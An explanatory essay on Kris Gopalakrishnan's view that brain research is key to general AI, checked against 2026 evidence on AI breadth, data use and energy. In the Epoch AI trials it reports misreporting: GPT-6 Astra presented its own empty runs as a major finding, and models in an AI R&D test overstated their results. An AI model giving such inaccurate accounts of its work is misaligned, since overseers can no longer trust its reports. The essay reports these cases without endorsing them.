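# Kris Gopalakrishnan's argument that understanding the brain is key to more general AI

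## What Gopalakrishnan has said about the brain and AI

Kris Gopalakrishnan is a co-founder and former chief executive of Infosys, the Indian software and consulting company, and one of India's largest private donors to brain research. Since the mid-2010s he has said that artificial intelligence (AI) is strong only in narrow areas, that it uses far more data and power than the brain does, and that brain research will lead to better computing. Together, these remarks suggest an argument that understanding the brain is the key to more general AI, but he has never set it out in one place. The remarks come from one short essay, a few forewords and a series of interviews, many of them mainly about philanthropy or ageing, so his own words need to be kept separate from any reconstruction of his argument.

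Gopalakrishnan told Bhatt, in *How Kris Gopalakrishnan Divides Every ₹100 Between Wealth and Philanthropy*, that he applied to only one medical college after school, did not get in and took a science degree instead. In 1975 he entered the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras for a master's in physics. He was introduced to computers there and left in 1979 with a second master's, in computer science. Two years later he and six colleagues founded Infosys. He was its chief executive from 2007 to 2011 and its vice-chairman until 2014. Since then he has invested in start-ups and paid for research through the Pratiksha Trust, a charity he set up with his wife. According to IIT Madras' *Impact of Giving*, a report on his donations, he chose brain research because it was close to computing, and added the study of ageing to give the work a social purpose. He also founded and chairs itihaasa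 Research and Digital, a nonprofit that studies technology in India and whose reports include several of his statements.

### The terms

Narrow AI performs well on one task or a limited family of tasks, such as playing Go or recognising faces. General AI, or human-level AI, is a system that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can do. In an IBM explainer, *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, Bergmann and Downie (2024) describe it as a hypothetical stage at which a machine matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities on any task, and say researchers have no consensus on what would qualify. Definitions differ, for instance, on whether bodily skill and emotion count, which affects how to read Gopalakrishnan's argument.

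Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program improves at a task by working through data, without a programmer spelling out the rules. A neural network is one kind of learning program, made of many simple connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the strength of its connection, adds them up and passes on a result. In the simplest kind of training, the program processes an example, compares its output with the right answer and slightly adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, it can handle examples that were not in its training data. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI, means training networks with many layers on large amounts of data.

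### What he said, and when

In January 2016 Gopalakrishnan discussed the research he had begun to fund in an interview with Krishnan (2016), *By getting into brain research, we gain and so does the world*. He said that India had to look at the kinds of computing that come out of brain research if it wanted to keep its competitive edge in information technology. As a precedent, he said that the scientists behind the digital computer thought the brain itself worked by "binary and logic". His statement that "understanding the brain is clearly needed for machine learning" best supports a strong reading of his views, but he did not explain why it is needed. He added only that one should also look at information processing with incomplete data, presumably because people manage well on partial evidence.

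Gopalakrishnan's fullest statement is *Taking AI Where the Human Brain Goes* (2017), a signed essay in an Infosys company magazine. He spends much of it praising AI. He describes an early generation of machine learning that handled single tasks, followed by neural networks, which borrow their structure from the nervous system. His examples of success include DeepFace, Facebook's face-recognition system, which learned from millions of uploaded images, and AlphaGo, the Go program whose 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol took experts weeks to understand.

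The resemblance to the brain is only partial, however, and the essay focuses on the consequences. Today's deep networks, he writes, "do not process information the way the human brain does". They are "highly data-dependent": even a simple task takes training, and a complex one takes large volumes of accurately labelled data. They also draw far more power "for the same amount of work" than the brain, which he says uses 20 watts. He points out that children can identify trees despite differences in size, shape and orientation, and argues that AI systems should likewise "learn with less data" or gather knowledge from their surroundings on their own. He gives no figures for how much power any machine draws or how many trees a child has to see.

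He looks for better methods in computational neuroscience, which uses mathematical and computer models to study how the brain processes information. He writes that a "nuanced understanding" of the brain's structure can help engineers restructure deep-learning models, and he expects this to improve how machines interpret speech, faces, gestures and tone of voice. The meanings of words change with context, so he thinks assistants such as Siri and Alexa will hold a meaningful conversation only when they can "think and speak" human language.

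In one passage, he predicts that a merger of human intelligence and AI will turn computers into "super-humans or humanoids" with abilities far beyond ours, if their models combine vision and language as the brain does. In another, he writes that creativity and strategic thinking still set people apart, that we do not fully understand what makes our intelligence unique, and that we "need to know more deeply how the human mind operates" to give machines emotional and social intelligence. This is the closest the essay comes to a claim about general AI, a term he does not use in it. He names a much more ordinary benefit of frugal, self-teaching programs, "truly personalized products and services".

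AI was only part of his reason for funding brain research. In November 2017 he spoke to FactorDaily, for *India's big data hunt for cures to its mental, ageing related diseases*, about a long-term study of ageing in rural Karnataka that his donations had launched. He wanted to know whether dementia affects Indians differently, and whether diet, yoga or speaking several languages offers some protection. He called the search for an answer to Alzheimer's disease "a long shot".

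The following March he shared a panel at the India Today Conclave in Mumbai with Murali Doraiswamy, a professor of psychiatry at Duke University. MediaNews4U reported in *Best way to predict the future is to create it* (2018) that Doraiswamy said machine intelligence was improving faster than human intelligence and moving towards matching it. He also thought that people might replicate a human brain in the next 45 to 50 years. Gopalakrishnan replied that machines were overtaking the brain "in narrow dimensions", but said of a machine that would mimic all human functions in the near future, "That's a little far fetched". The two men disagreed less than the exchange suggests, since 45 years is not the near future and Gopalakrishnan gave no date of his own. In the article's account, he did not name brain research as what was missing.

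Gopalakrishnan mentions general AI by name in only one known text, a foreword from December 2018. It appears in both itihaasa Research and Digital's *Landscape of Brain Research in India* (2018) and a companion volume, *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning Research in India* (2018). He explains artificial general intelligence as "human-like intelligence" and calls it "still only an aspirational goal of AI". He then quotes I. J. Good, a statistician from Alan Turing's codebreaking team, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people in every intellectual activity could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Gopalakrishnan does not predict whether the world will ever reach that point, writing, "Only time will tell." Earlier in the foreword, he pairs AI with brain science as the forces behind a fourth industrial revolution. But he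 does not say that general AI depends on brain science, and the passage from Good describes machines improving machines, with no role for neuroscience.

The researchers in India whom itihaasa interviewed for the two volumes were more definite than its chairman. The 31 neuroscientists broadly agreed that their field would inspire future developments in AI, and the 25 AI researchers generally agreed too. But in 2018 fewer than one in ten of these AI researchers had an active project involving neuroscience, while at least four in ten of the neuroscientists were working across the two fields.

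After 2018 his remarks are about computing in general. In February 2021 he told Ghosh (2021), in *The Conversation Kris Gopalakrishnan*, an interview for Fortune India, that he had picked two areas of brain science: the ageing brain and its disorders, and "brain-inspired computing", which means software or hardware whose design borrows from how the brain works. A few months later, in *Set ambitious project goals*, he explained the same choice to Pulakkat (2021) from an investor's perspective, saying that an emerging technology offers huge opportunities to those who "get in at the right time". In 2023 he spoke at a workshop at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru. According to the summary in IISc's *Provocateur Session*, he urged everyone to understand AI's uses, implications and limitations, but the summary does not list those limitations.

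Gopalakrishnan makes a bolder claim in his foreword to itihaasa Research and Digital's *Brain Co-Processors*, which went online in June 2024. He writes that he strongly believes "some of the next disruptions in computing" will come from understanding how the brain works. A brain co-processor is a device that records brain activity, interprets it with an AI program and sends signals back to the brain or to an artificial limb, for example to help someone recover from a stroke. This is a use of AI to help the brain, and the foreword gives no example of an understanding of the brain leading to a disruption in computing.

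The 2026 sources focus on efficiency. In April, itihaasa and a centre at IISc published *The Architectural Imperative* (2026), whose subtitle calls brain-inspired hardware "the Key to Sustainable AI". The paper addresses the problem of energy use and proposes hardware that computes in the same place where it stores data. This is the position of Gopalakrishnan's organisation and not necessarily his own wording, but he said something similar to Bhatt in an Outlook Business interview. The interview is undated but probably comes from the middle of 2026, since the magazine displayed its 1 June 2026 issue alongside it. Gopalakrishnan said that neural networks and AI took inspiration from the brain, yet the brain "remains the most efficient computing system nature has created". He wants to understand it better and use the insights for "more efficient models of computing".

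The sources for his most recent appearances don't mention the brain or general AI. The abstract of his lecture at the Indian Institute of Astrophysics, *Intelligence Era and Science*, from about August 2026, opens with the claim that we have entered "an era of intelligence available to all". On 12 November 2026, he discussed private funding for research in Business Standard's *Indian firms must step up acquisitions to boost innovation*. Five days later, at the Bengaluru Tech Summit, he warned of errors and security holes in AI-written code and told engineers to learn to review it, as Free Press Journal reported in *AI Impact On IT Jobs*. His last known statement on general AI is the foreword of December 2018.

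### The argument, rebuilt

The following is a reconstruction. The individual claims are mostly his, and the order and the links between them are not.

1. AI outdoes people only in narrow areas. He said this at the 2018 conclave.
2. Today's neural networks need too much data and too much power. This is the central complaint of the 2017 essay.
3. The brain does comparable work with much less of both, so much less must be enough. The essay supplies the comparison and leaves the inference to the reader.
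4. Knowledge of how the brain works will supply the methods that AI lacks. He has said versions of this since 2016, some more cautious than others.
5. Brain research therefore deserves funding, and India in particular should invest in it.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. A working brain proves that efficient intelligence is possible, but its existence does not show how to build it. Someone could accept the first three premises and still expect engineers to find their own method.

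Premises 1 and 2 also describe different failings, one of breadth and the other of cost, and a system could have either without the other. It could be cheap to train, for example, and still do only one thing. To get from frugality to generality, the argument needs a further step, perhaps that a learner who needs few examples can pick up a new task as it comes along, without waiting for somebody to assemble a new training set. The example of the child who recognises trees suggests this step, but Gopalakrishnan never states it.

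Premise 5, by contrast, has support that doesn't depend on brain research advancing AI. Dementia alone would justify much of the spending. Gopalakrishnan told Krishnan that one of the professors he funds could hire six exceptional people in India for the cost of three research associates in the United States, and at IISc in 2023 he suggested that one dollar spent in India could match five spent in America. He also argues that brain research might help the country's software industry keep its place. The cost and industry arguments are reasons to do the research in India if it is worth doing at all.

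### How much he is claiming

The argument can end in conclusions of quite different strength, and his sentences do not support them equally.

His most modest claim is that brain research can make computing more efficient. He says this directly in the 2026 interview, and the complaint about power in the 2017 essay suggests it too. The claim would be true even if studying the brain led only to a chip that runs existing programs on less electricity.

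A stronger conclusion, stated almost word for word in the 2024 foreword, is that brain research will produce some of the next disruptions in computing. "Some" allows for disruptions from other sources, and a disruption in computing need not be a step towards general AI.

The strongest claim, that general AI requires an understanding of the brain, rests mostly on inference. In 2016 Gopalakrishnan said such understanding was "clearly needed", but he was speaking of machine learning. Machine learning already worked without it, so he must have meant that it was needed for further progress, and he did not say how much further. The 2017 essay does state a need to know how the mind operates, but for emotional and social intelligence, which makes it a requirement for general AI only if the definition of general AI includes emotion. The 2018 foreword discusses general AI but does not state that it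 requires an understanding of the brain. A reader could reach the strongest claim by combining the three, but Gopalakrishnan has not done so in any known statement.

His wording has also softened over the decade, from "clearly needed" in 2016 to "some of the next disruptions" in 2024 and "more efficient models" in 2026. He may have changed his mind, or the difference may just as well reflect what each interviewer asked. The remarks are too few and too short to tell which.

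## Is AI still narrow, and how far off is human-level intelligence?

In a 2018 exchange with Gopalakrishnan, Murali Doraiswamy thought a replica of the human brain would be possible in 45 to 50 years. According to MediaNews4U, he also said that doctors had been beating AI a decade earlier but that 40 per cent of them were now losing to it. Gopalakrishnan agreed that AI was outdoing people, but only "in narrow dimensions", and he doubted that a machine would soon "mimic all human functions".

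"Narrow" was a fair description at the time. The systems he had praised a year earlier each did only one thing. AlphaGo played Go, and DeepFace recognised faces.

The two men had different targets, and neither is quite general AI. A machine could do every kind of intellectual work without being a copy of a brain. "All human functions", read literally, also includes much that isn't intellectual work, such as cooking a meal, carrying a child upstairs or comforting a friend. A system that could do most office and laboratory work would transform the economy but still fail Gopalakrishnan's test if it couldn't do these things. As of 2026, whether he was right depends on which standard one applies.

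### The abilities he said machines lacked

His 2017 essay in the Infosys magazine is easier to check than the remark on the panel, because it names particular abilities. The first is language. He thought digital assistants could not yet handle complex requests or hold a meaningful dialogue. The assistants of 2026 run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text, and often images, to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to carry out tasks. One such model, GPT-6 Astra, now handles complex requests, though people can argue over whether it thinks. OpenAI, the company behind it and ChatGPT, describes it filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar, and researching a subject online before drafting a summary in the user's email. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, Astra scored 72.6%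 at roughly 40 minutes a task, while the company's previous model scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

He also wanted models that combine vision and language as the brain does. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) put a GPT Astra model in charge of a real humanoid robot in a kitchen the system had never seen. The model chose from a library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. One user told the robot, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" The medicine was out of view and the user didn't say where it was, so the system had to use language, vision and memory together, looking through stored camera images to find it.

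Strategic thinking is harder to judge because the good evidence comes from games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that by October 2026 the best models won more than nine runs in ten at the basic difficulty of *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game that models could hardly beat six months earlier. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, tests something closer to general ability, since the player has to explore and work out the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. However, the software vendor MindStudio attributes a large part of Astra's performance to the software around the model, and gives Astra's score under the standard set-up as 62.7%. R&D World also points out that the games are bounded and deterministic, so the same move always has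 the same effect. Companies and laboratories rarely face such bounded and predictable strategic problems.

The essay's claim that creativity sets people apart has held up worst. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach until, he said, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). It is hard to see how finding a proof that mathematicians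 had sought for 167 years could take no creativity. However, Riemann posed the question, and choosing which questions to ask may be a separate talent.

That leaves emotional and social intelligence, which he thought required a deeper knowledge of the mind. The evidence here is thin. Doraiswamy predicted on the 2018 panel that robots could become psychiatric counsellors, and Republic World's *Watch Out For The Next 5 Years* (2026) quotes Gopalakrishnan as saying in February 2026 that people who lack companions "go to machines". This suggests that people will accept a machine's company, but it isn't evidence of how well the machine understands them.

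### Forty-one per cent of the freelance jobs

Individual successes don't show whether AI is still narrow, since each could come from a different specialist program. A better test is to give the same model many kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index does this with real freelance projects, including 3D design, architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the index, it includes 240 projects in 23 fields, all from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

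Each project comes with the client's brief and input files. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept it. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025 to 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the following summer. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the newest model, about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

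Better models account for only part of the early rise. By the summer the testers were also giving each model up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised the draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had $150 per project, and the others had $50. But a real customer could have given the models the same help. A program that does one task or a limited family of tasks would score far below 41% across 23 fields on any budget, so by that definition the best AI of late 2026 is not narrow.

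It is not general either, because nearly six in ten of the projects still fail. In the summer's results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was asked to redesign a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Fable 5's engagement ring looked good at first, but closer inspection showed flaws in the prongs. The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from people. A judge had to open and inspect the 3D file to see that the bathroom picture didn't match it, and the AI judge was weak at the same kind of software work as the AI it was grading.

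### Jagged intelligence

Researchers call this unevenness "jagged intelligence". A person who can solve an olympiad problem can also do school arithmetic, and a job that takes a person a week is usually harder than one that takes an hour. AI systems often don't follow this pattern. On the Remote Labor Index, the models' success rate did not fall as projects took humans longer, and if anything it rose slightly. The models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time video game, both of which can be quick work for a professional.

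The research group Epoch AI found similar unevenness when it tried to hand over its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on the standards they would apply to an employee. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, which was still a fail because someone would have had to find and fix the rest. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. The one clear success was basic charts, which Fable 5.1 made well enough that Epoch dropped the task from the test and partly automated it. A month later, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with the newest models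 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard.

AI is also weaker at inventing than its results in mathematics would suggest. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test in which two models tried to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in writing. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method. R&D World describes a separate trial in which agents worked for six days on budgets of $3,000. They read the literature, wrote the code and ran the experiments competently, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and their papers received scores of "reject" and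 "strong reject".

Feedback is one likely reason AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis but fail in these trials. Lean immediately checks whether a step in a proof is valid, so a program can try, fail and correct itself many times. There is no similarly quick way to check whether a research idea is worth a month's work. Alpöge also guided Claude's approach, while the agents in the trials had to choose their own. If this explanation is right, the gap should be smallest in fields where a computer can check the answer, and it should close more slowly elsewhere.

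The gaps are even larger in the physical world, which matters for the stricter standard of "all human functions". In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model could practise a task five times, keeping only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, a striking result for a model not designed to control robots.

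Such models need help with movement, however. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, found that they mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a separate controller that has already learned to move the body.

AI models can also misread their surroundings. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios. With the robot, they often failed to understand what was around them, and one of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these are not rates to expect in a home. But a model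 that refuses to give a toddler a knife in a written scenario, then does it with a robot because it misjudged the scene, is a good example of jaggedness.

The first premise therefore needs rewording. Gopalakrishnan's doubt about a machine that would mimic all human functions has held up for more than eight years. But "narrow dimensions" no longer describes the best systems, which work across many fields, though unreliably in most. To supply what AI lacks, brain research will have to help more with reliability, judgement and physical understanding than with breadth.

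### How far off?

Several of the field's best-known figures gave forecasts at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said general AI was on the horizon, "maybe within the next five years", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The same magazine's account of his keynote conversation, *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain*, reports his estimate as five to eight years.

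Hassabis defines general AI as a system with the full spectrum of human cognitive abilities, including creativity and long-term strategic thinking, that is also reliable across tasks. He said current systems fall short because they stop learning once their training ends, whereas people learn from each new experience. They also can plan over short periods but not over years, and they fail at easy versions of problems they have already mastered. He proposed testing creativity by training a model only on what people knew before 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did. This test is harder than proving the Riemann hypothesis because nobody would give the model the question.

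Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the same summit that human-level AI was still years away and that expectations were "overblown". According to Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026), he argued that an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions and that large language models cannot do this. To do so, they would need a "world model", an internal representation of how the world behaves. He doubted that text could ever supply one, because all the public text on the internet contains too little information compared with what a child takes in through the senses in its first years.

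Hassabis and LeCun hardly disagree on timing, because five years is also "years away", but they differ over method. Hassabis thinks today's large models will almost certainly be a critical part of the first general AI, but is unsure whether they will be enough. LeCun thinks they lack something fundamental.

Both spoke before the autumn's results, some of which count against LeCun. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact world models made of logical rules and using them to plan. That is roughly what he said a language model could not do, although a turn-based puzzle is far simpler than a kitchen. The robot experiments support him more, since models that reason well about a situation in writing still lose track of it when they have to see and act. Hassabis's point about learning also partly holds. The models in the humanoid test did improve on what they knew by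 keeping notes, but this is closer to looking something up than to acquiring a skill.

The heads of the companies selling AI gave shorter forecasts. At the summit, OpenAI's Sam Altman said early versions of "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the world was nearing systems that surpass most humans at most tasks. Altman went further in August. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI's Secretive Astra AI Can Work for Days and Invent New Knowledge* (2026) summed up his forecast as general AI by 2026. A Ukrainian report, ZN.UA's *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*, gives a more careful version, in which OpenAI might have a system of that level for internal use by the end of the year. Outsiders would find it difficult to check a forecast about an internal system, and the forecast depends heavily on what Altman counts as general AI. OpenAI's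 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was vaguer. In an essay described in International Business Times' *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Warns No One Is Ready for AI's Next Leap* (2026), he recalled early results in 2023 that convinced him machines meaningfully smarter than people could emerge within his lifetime.

### Gopalakrishnan on the pace of AI

Gopalakrishnan's own recent forecasts concern AI's economic effects. Oberoi (2025), in *From IT to AI*, reports an October 2025 speech in which Gopalakrishnan compared AI to the computer revolution of six decades earlier. He said it could raise output two to five times for those who embraced it, and that 5.5 million IT professionals would need retraining. The next month, at the Bengaluru Tech Summit, he said AI was where computing had been in the 1980s and would affect industries "for the next 30 to 50 years, maybe faster", according to interview excerpts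 in TelecomLive's *R&D investments will decide India's AI tech gains*. This range resembles Doraiswamy's, but it describes how long a technology takes to spread through the economy, not when AI will reach human-level intelligence.

He made the same argument at the New Delhi summit. He told Republic World that AI was already improving personal productivity, for example by summarising documents and picking out the main points of spreadsheets, but that connecting it to a large company's internal systems and changing how the company works would take longer. He did not expect mass unemployment. Indian bank staff went on strike against computers in 1985, when the banks employed around 1.1 million people, and he estimated that they now employ 3 to 4 million, though he stressed that his figures were only indicative. He said that in 20 years, with India's population falling, people will be asking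 whether machines can replace the missing workers.

The comparison with bank computers depends on AI leaving plenty for people to do, as earlier machines did. AI that could do all kinds of intellectual work might not, because it could take the new jobs as well as the old ones. Gopalakrishnan's optimism about employment fits best with a future where AI remains far from general for some decades, or where people want human workers anyway. He has not said which he expects.

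## Does AI need too much data and energy?

Gopalakrishnan's next two premises are that neural networks need too much data and power, and that the brain needs much less. His 2017 essay for Infosys gave little basis for measuring either claim, but enough figures now exist to check both. The brain still takes far less data and energy to train, but it no longer uses less energy than AI to produce some kinds of finished work.

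### A hundred million words

Language offers the best comparison of how much data people and AI use, because researchers can count words. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. They round this up to 100 million for BabyLM, a yearly contest in which teams train language models on no more words than a child would hear.

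The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). If a token averages three-quarters of a word, that is about 25 trillion words, or 250,000 times the child's total. Warstadt and colleagues put the gap at 1,000 to 10,000 times for 2023 models, so it has grown. The Stanford neuroscientist Surya Ganguli calculates that a person would need about 24,000 years to read a trillion words (Ganguli (2024), in *Can AI Match the Human Brain?*). At that speed, reading V4-Pro's training data would take about 600,000 years.

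Models need so much text because each addition helps less than the one before. A model's error falls roughly as a power of the amount of data, E = c × D^(−α), where D is the amount of data, c is a constant and α is a small number. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would reduce the error by about a fifth, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. Ganguli attributes this to redundancy, since a model that has seen billions of examples learns little from another random one. His group used ideas from statistical physics to find that the error falls much faster if each new example is chosen to add something new.

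Word counts, however, leave out most of what a child takes in. If LeCun is right about how much information reaches a child through the senses, children don't learn from especially little data; they just get it from a different source. But it isn't clear how much this extra data helps with language, since children born blind also learn to talk. BabyLM has let teams train on captioned pictures as well as text, and no such entry beat the organisers' baseline models in 2024 or 2025. This is weak evidence, because the ready-made image data may have held the entries back, and looking at captioned photographs is very different from handling objects.

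Evolution had also shaped the child's brain before birth. Ganguli replies that human DNA holds only about 700 megabytes, which he equates to 600 million words. Even with that added to the child's 100 million, V4-Pro still has about 36,000 times as much. This rules out the idea that children inherit a large store of facts, but evolution may still have contributed a lot, because a short program can describe a very good way of learning. The size of the genome also doesn't measure how much trial and error evolution needed to find what it passed on.

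A third reply is that V4-Pro knows far more than a child. Its training text included mathematics, program code, scientific papers and many languages, and no 12-year-old could answer questions on all of them. Some of the 250,000-fold difference is therefore due to the model's broader knowledge. A fairer test would train a model on only as many words as a child encounters and ask it to do only what a child can do.

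### Training on a child's ration

BabyLM comes close to this test. Teams may train a model on up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder category, and the organisers supply a collection of conversations, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopaedia articles. The main grammar test uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Other tests cover comprehension and knowledge of the world.

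In the first contest in 2023, the winning design did better overall than Llama 2, a Meta model trained on trillions of words. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Bigger is not always better* that some of the best entries were only a few percentage points below people at judging grammar. A neural network can therefore learn most English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. But the early entries could go over the same text without limit, which no child can do. Since 2025, the rules have limited entries to about ten passes.

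*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, under the new limit, some entries matched a much larger Llama model on grammar, but all fell short of people on comprehension. In the 100-million-word category, none of the leading entries beat the previous year's winning design. Another study at the same workshop found that such models were well behind children at detecting when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for instance by saying something irrelevant.

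Imitating how children learn has helped less than one might expect. In 2023, many teams trained their models on simple text first and harder text later, as a school would, but this mostly failed. The best entries of 2025 changed the network's design or how it was trained. A participant writing in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) was more positive, saying that borrowing some ideas from how people acquire language can improve learning.

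*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new category for 2026 in which teams divide 100 million words between English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best grammar scores on the 6 May leaderboard were 80.75% in English, 81.7% in Dutch and 78.6% in Chinese. The entry that Edman and Fraser describe in *Qwenfant* (2026) led the multilingual category when they submitted it, averaging 52.4 across all tests against 45.9 for the official baseline.

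Edman and Fraser used a larger language model to cut filler from conversations and translate the text, and that model had learned from far more text than a child hears. Some of their entry's efficiency therefore depended on that extra text, but probably not most of it. On the tests available during development, their changes added 10.7 points, and 6.3 of these came simply from joining short fragments, such as "Right", into longer passages.

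### Learning to recognise a tree

How far AI falls short of the tree-spotting child in Gopalakrishnan's example depends on the kind of learning. A network's connection strengths normally stay fixed after training, but the model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. *The novelty exposed* (2026) recounts how OpenAI tested it in 2020 with GPT-3, an early large language model.

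An untrained network needs a great many pictures to learn what "tree" means because it must first learn about edges, shadows and leaves. A two-year-old who learns the word from a picture book has already spent two years looking at things, so comparing the two leaves out most of the child's learning. It is fairer to compare the child with a trained model that receives a few labelled photographs of an unfamiliar species.

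The Batch (2025), a machine learning newsletter, describes a method that adapts a trained language model to a new type of data, such as satellite images or diagrams of molecules, with as few as 32 examples. With 32 astronomical images, its captions scored over 215 on a measure of how well they matched human ones, while the next-best method scored 105. The researchers used the examples to adjust a small add-on network, not as part of a prompt. They had already trained this network on large collections of pictures, sounds and videos, so the 32 examples were in addition to extensive earlier training.

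In-context learning also requires a lot of prior training. Charpentier and colleagues found that it doesn't emerge reliably in models trained on only about as much language as a child hears. They cite evidence that the necessary mechanism develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times that amount. Unlike the child, who remembers the tree, a model loses what it picks up from a prompt when the conversation ends, unless other software saves it.

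Andrew Ng, a well-known teacher of deep learning, concedes much of Gopalakrishnan's point. In a December 2025 letter in The Batch, he wrote that a typical person has seen vastly less text than a leading model but can generalise to a far wider range of tasks. He suggested that people may benefit from continuous learning, better ways of representing what they see, and "many other mechanisms that we do not yet understand". AI companies make up for their models' weaker generalisation with laborious work, such as preparing data for each subject and building simulated environments for training.

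Ng gave as an example that models struggled to use simple websites reliably. GPT-6 Astra has since become much better at this, but the models' failures on freelance projects suggest that his broader point still holds. Ng expected piecemeal improvements to keep progress rapid despite such problems.

Gopalakrishnan is right that AI needs far more data than people do, at least for training. Whether it needs too much depends on how much is available. The internet has plenty of text in English but much less in many smaller languages and specialist fields, where AI that could learn from less data would be most useful.

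### Twenty watts

The brain uses energy at a rate of 20 watts, which adds up to about 175 kilowatt-hours a year. Over 20 years, roughly the time from birth to the end of a university degree, it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours.

Ganguli says that training a large model can draw as much as 10 million watts, the power of 500,000 brains. To turn this into energy, one also has to know how long the training lasts. Developers seldom publish a total, but the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro allows a rough estimate. The model has 1.6 trillion adjustable connections, of which it uses 49 billion for any one token. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active connection per token:

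6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

If each chip manages 400 trillion useful operations a second and draws a kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, the training would take about 7 million chip-hours. It would use about 7 gigawatt-hours, 2,000 times the 3.5 megawatt-hours a brain uses in 20 years. The assumptions about the chips could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and the estimate leaves out failed runs and later fine-tuning, but no reasonable correction would bring the figure close to the brain's.

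On the other hand, a company can train a model once and copy it, while every child has to learn from scratch. If a million people use the model, the energy used to train it comes to 7 kilowatt-hours per person, which is about what a brain uses in two weeks.

A single answer uses much less energy. Google's engineers report in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, the ordinary processors and memory around them used 0.06, and idle machines and data-centre overheads, such as cooling, used the rest. A narrower method of counting gives 0.10 watt-hours. A brain uses 0.24 watt-hours in 43 seconds.

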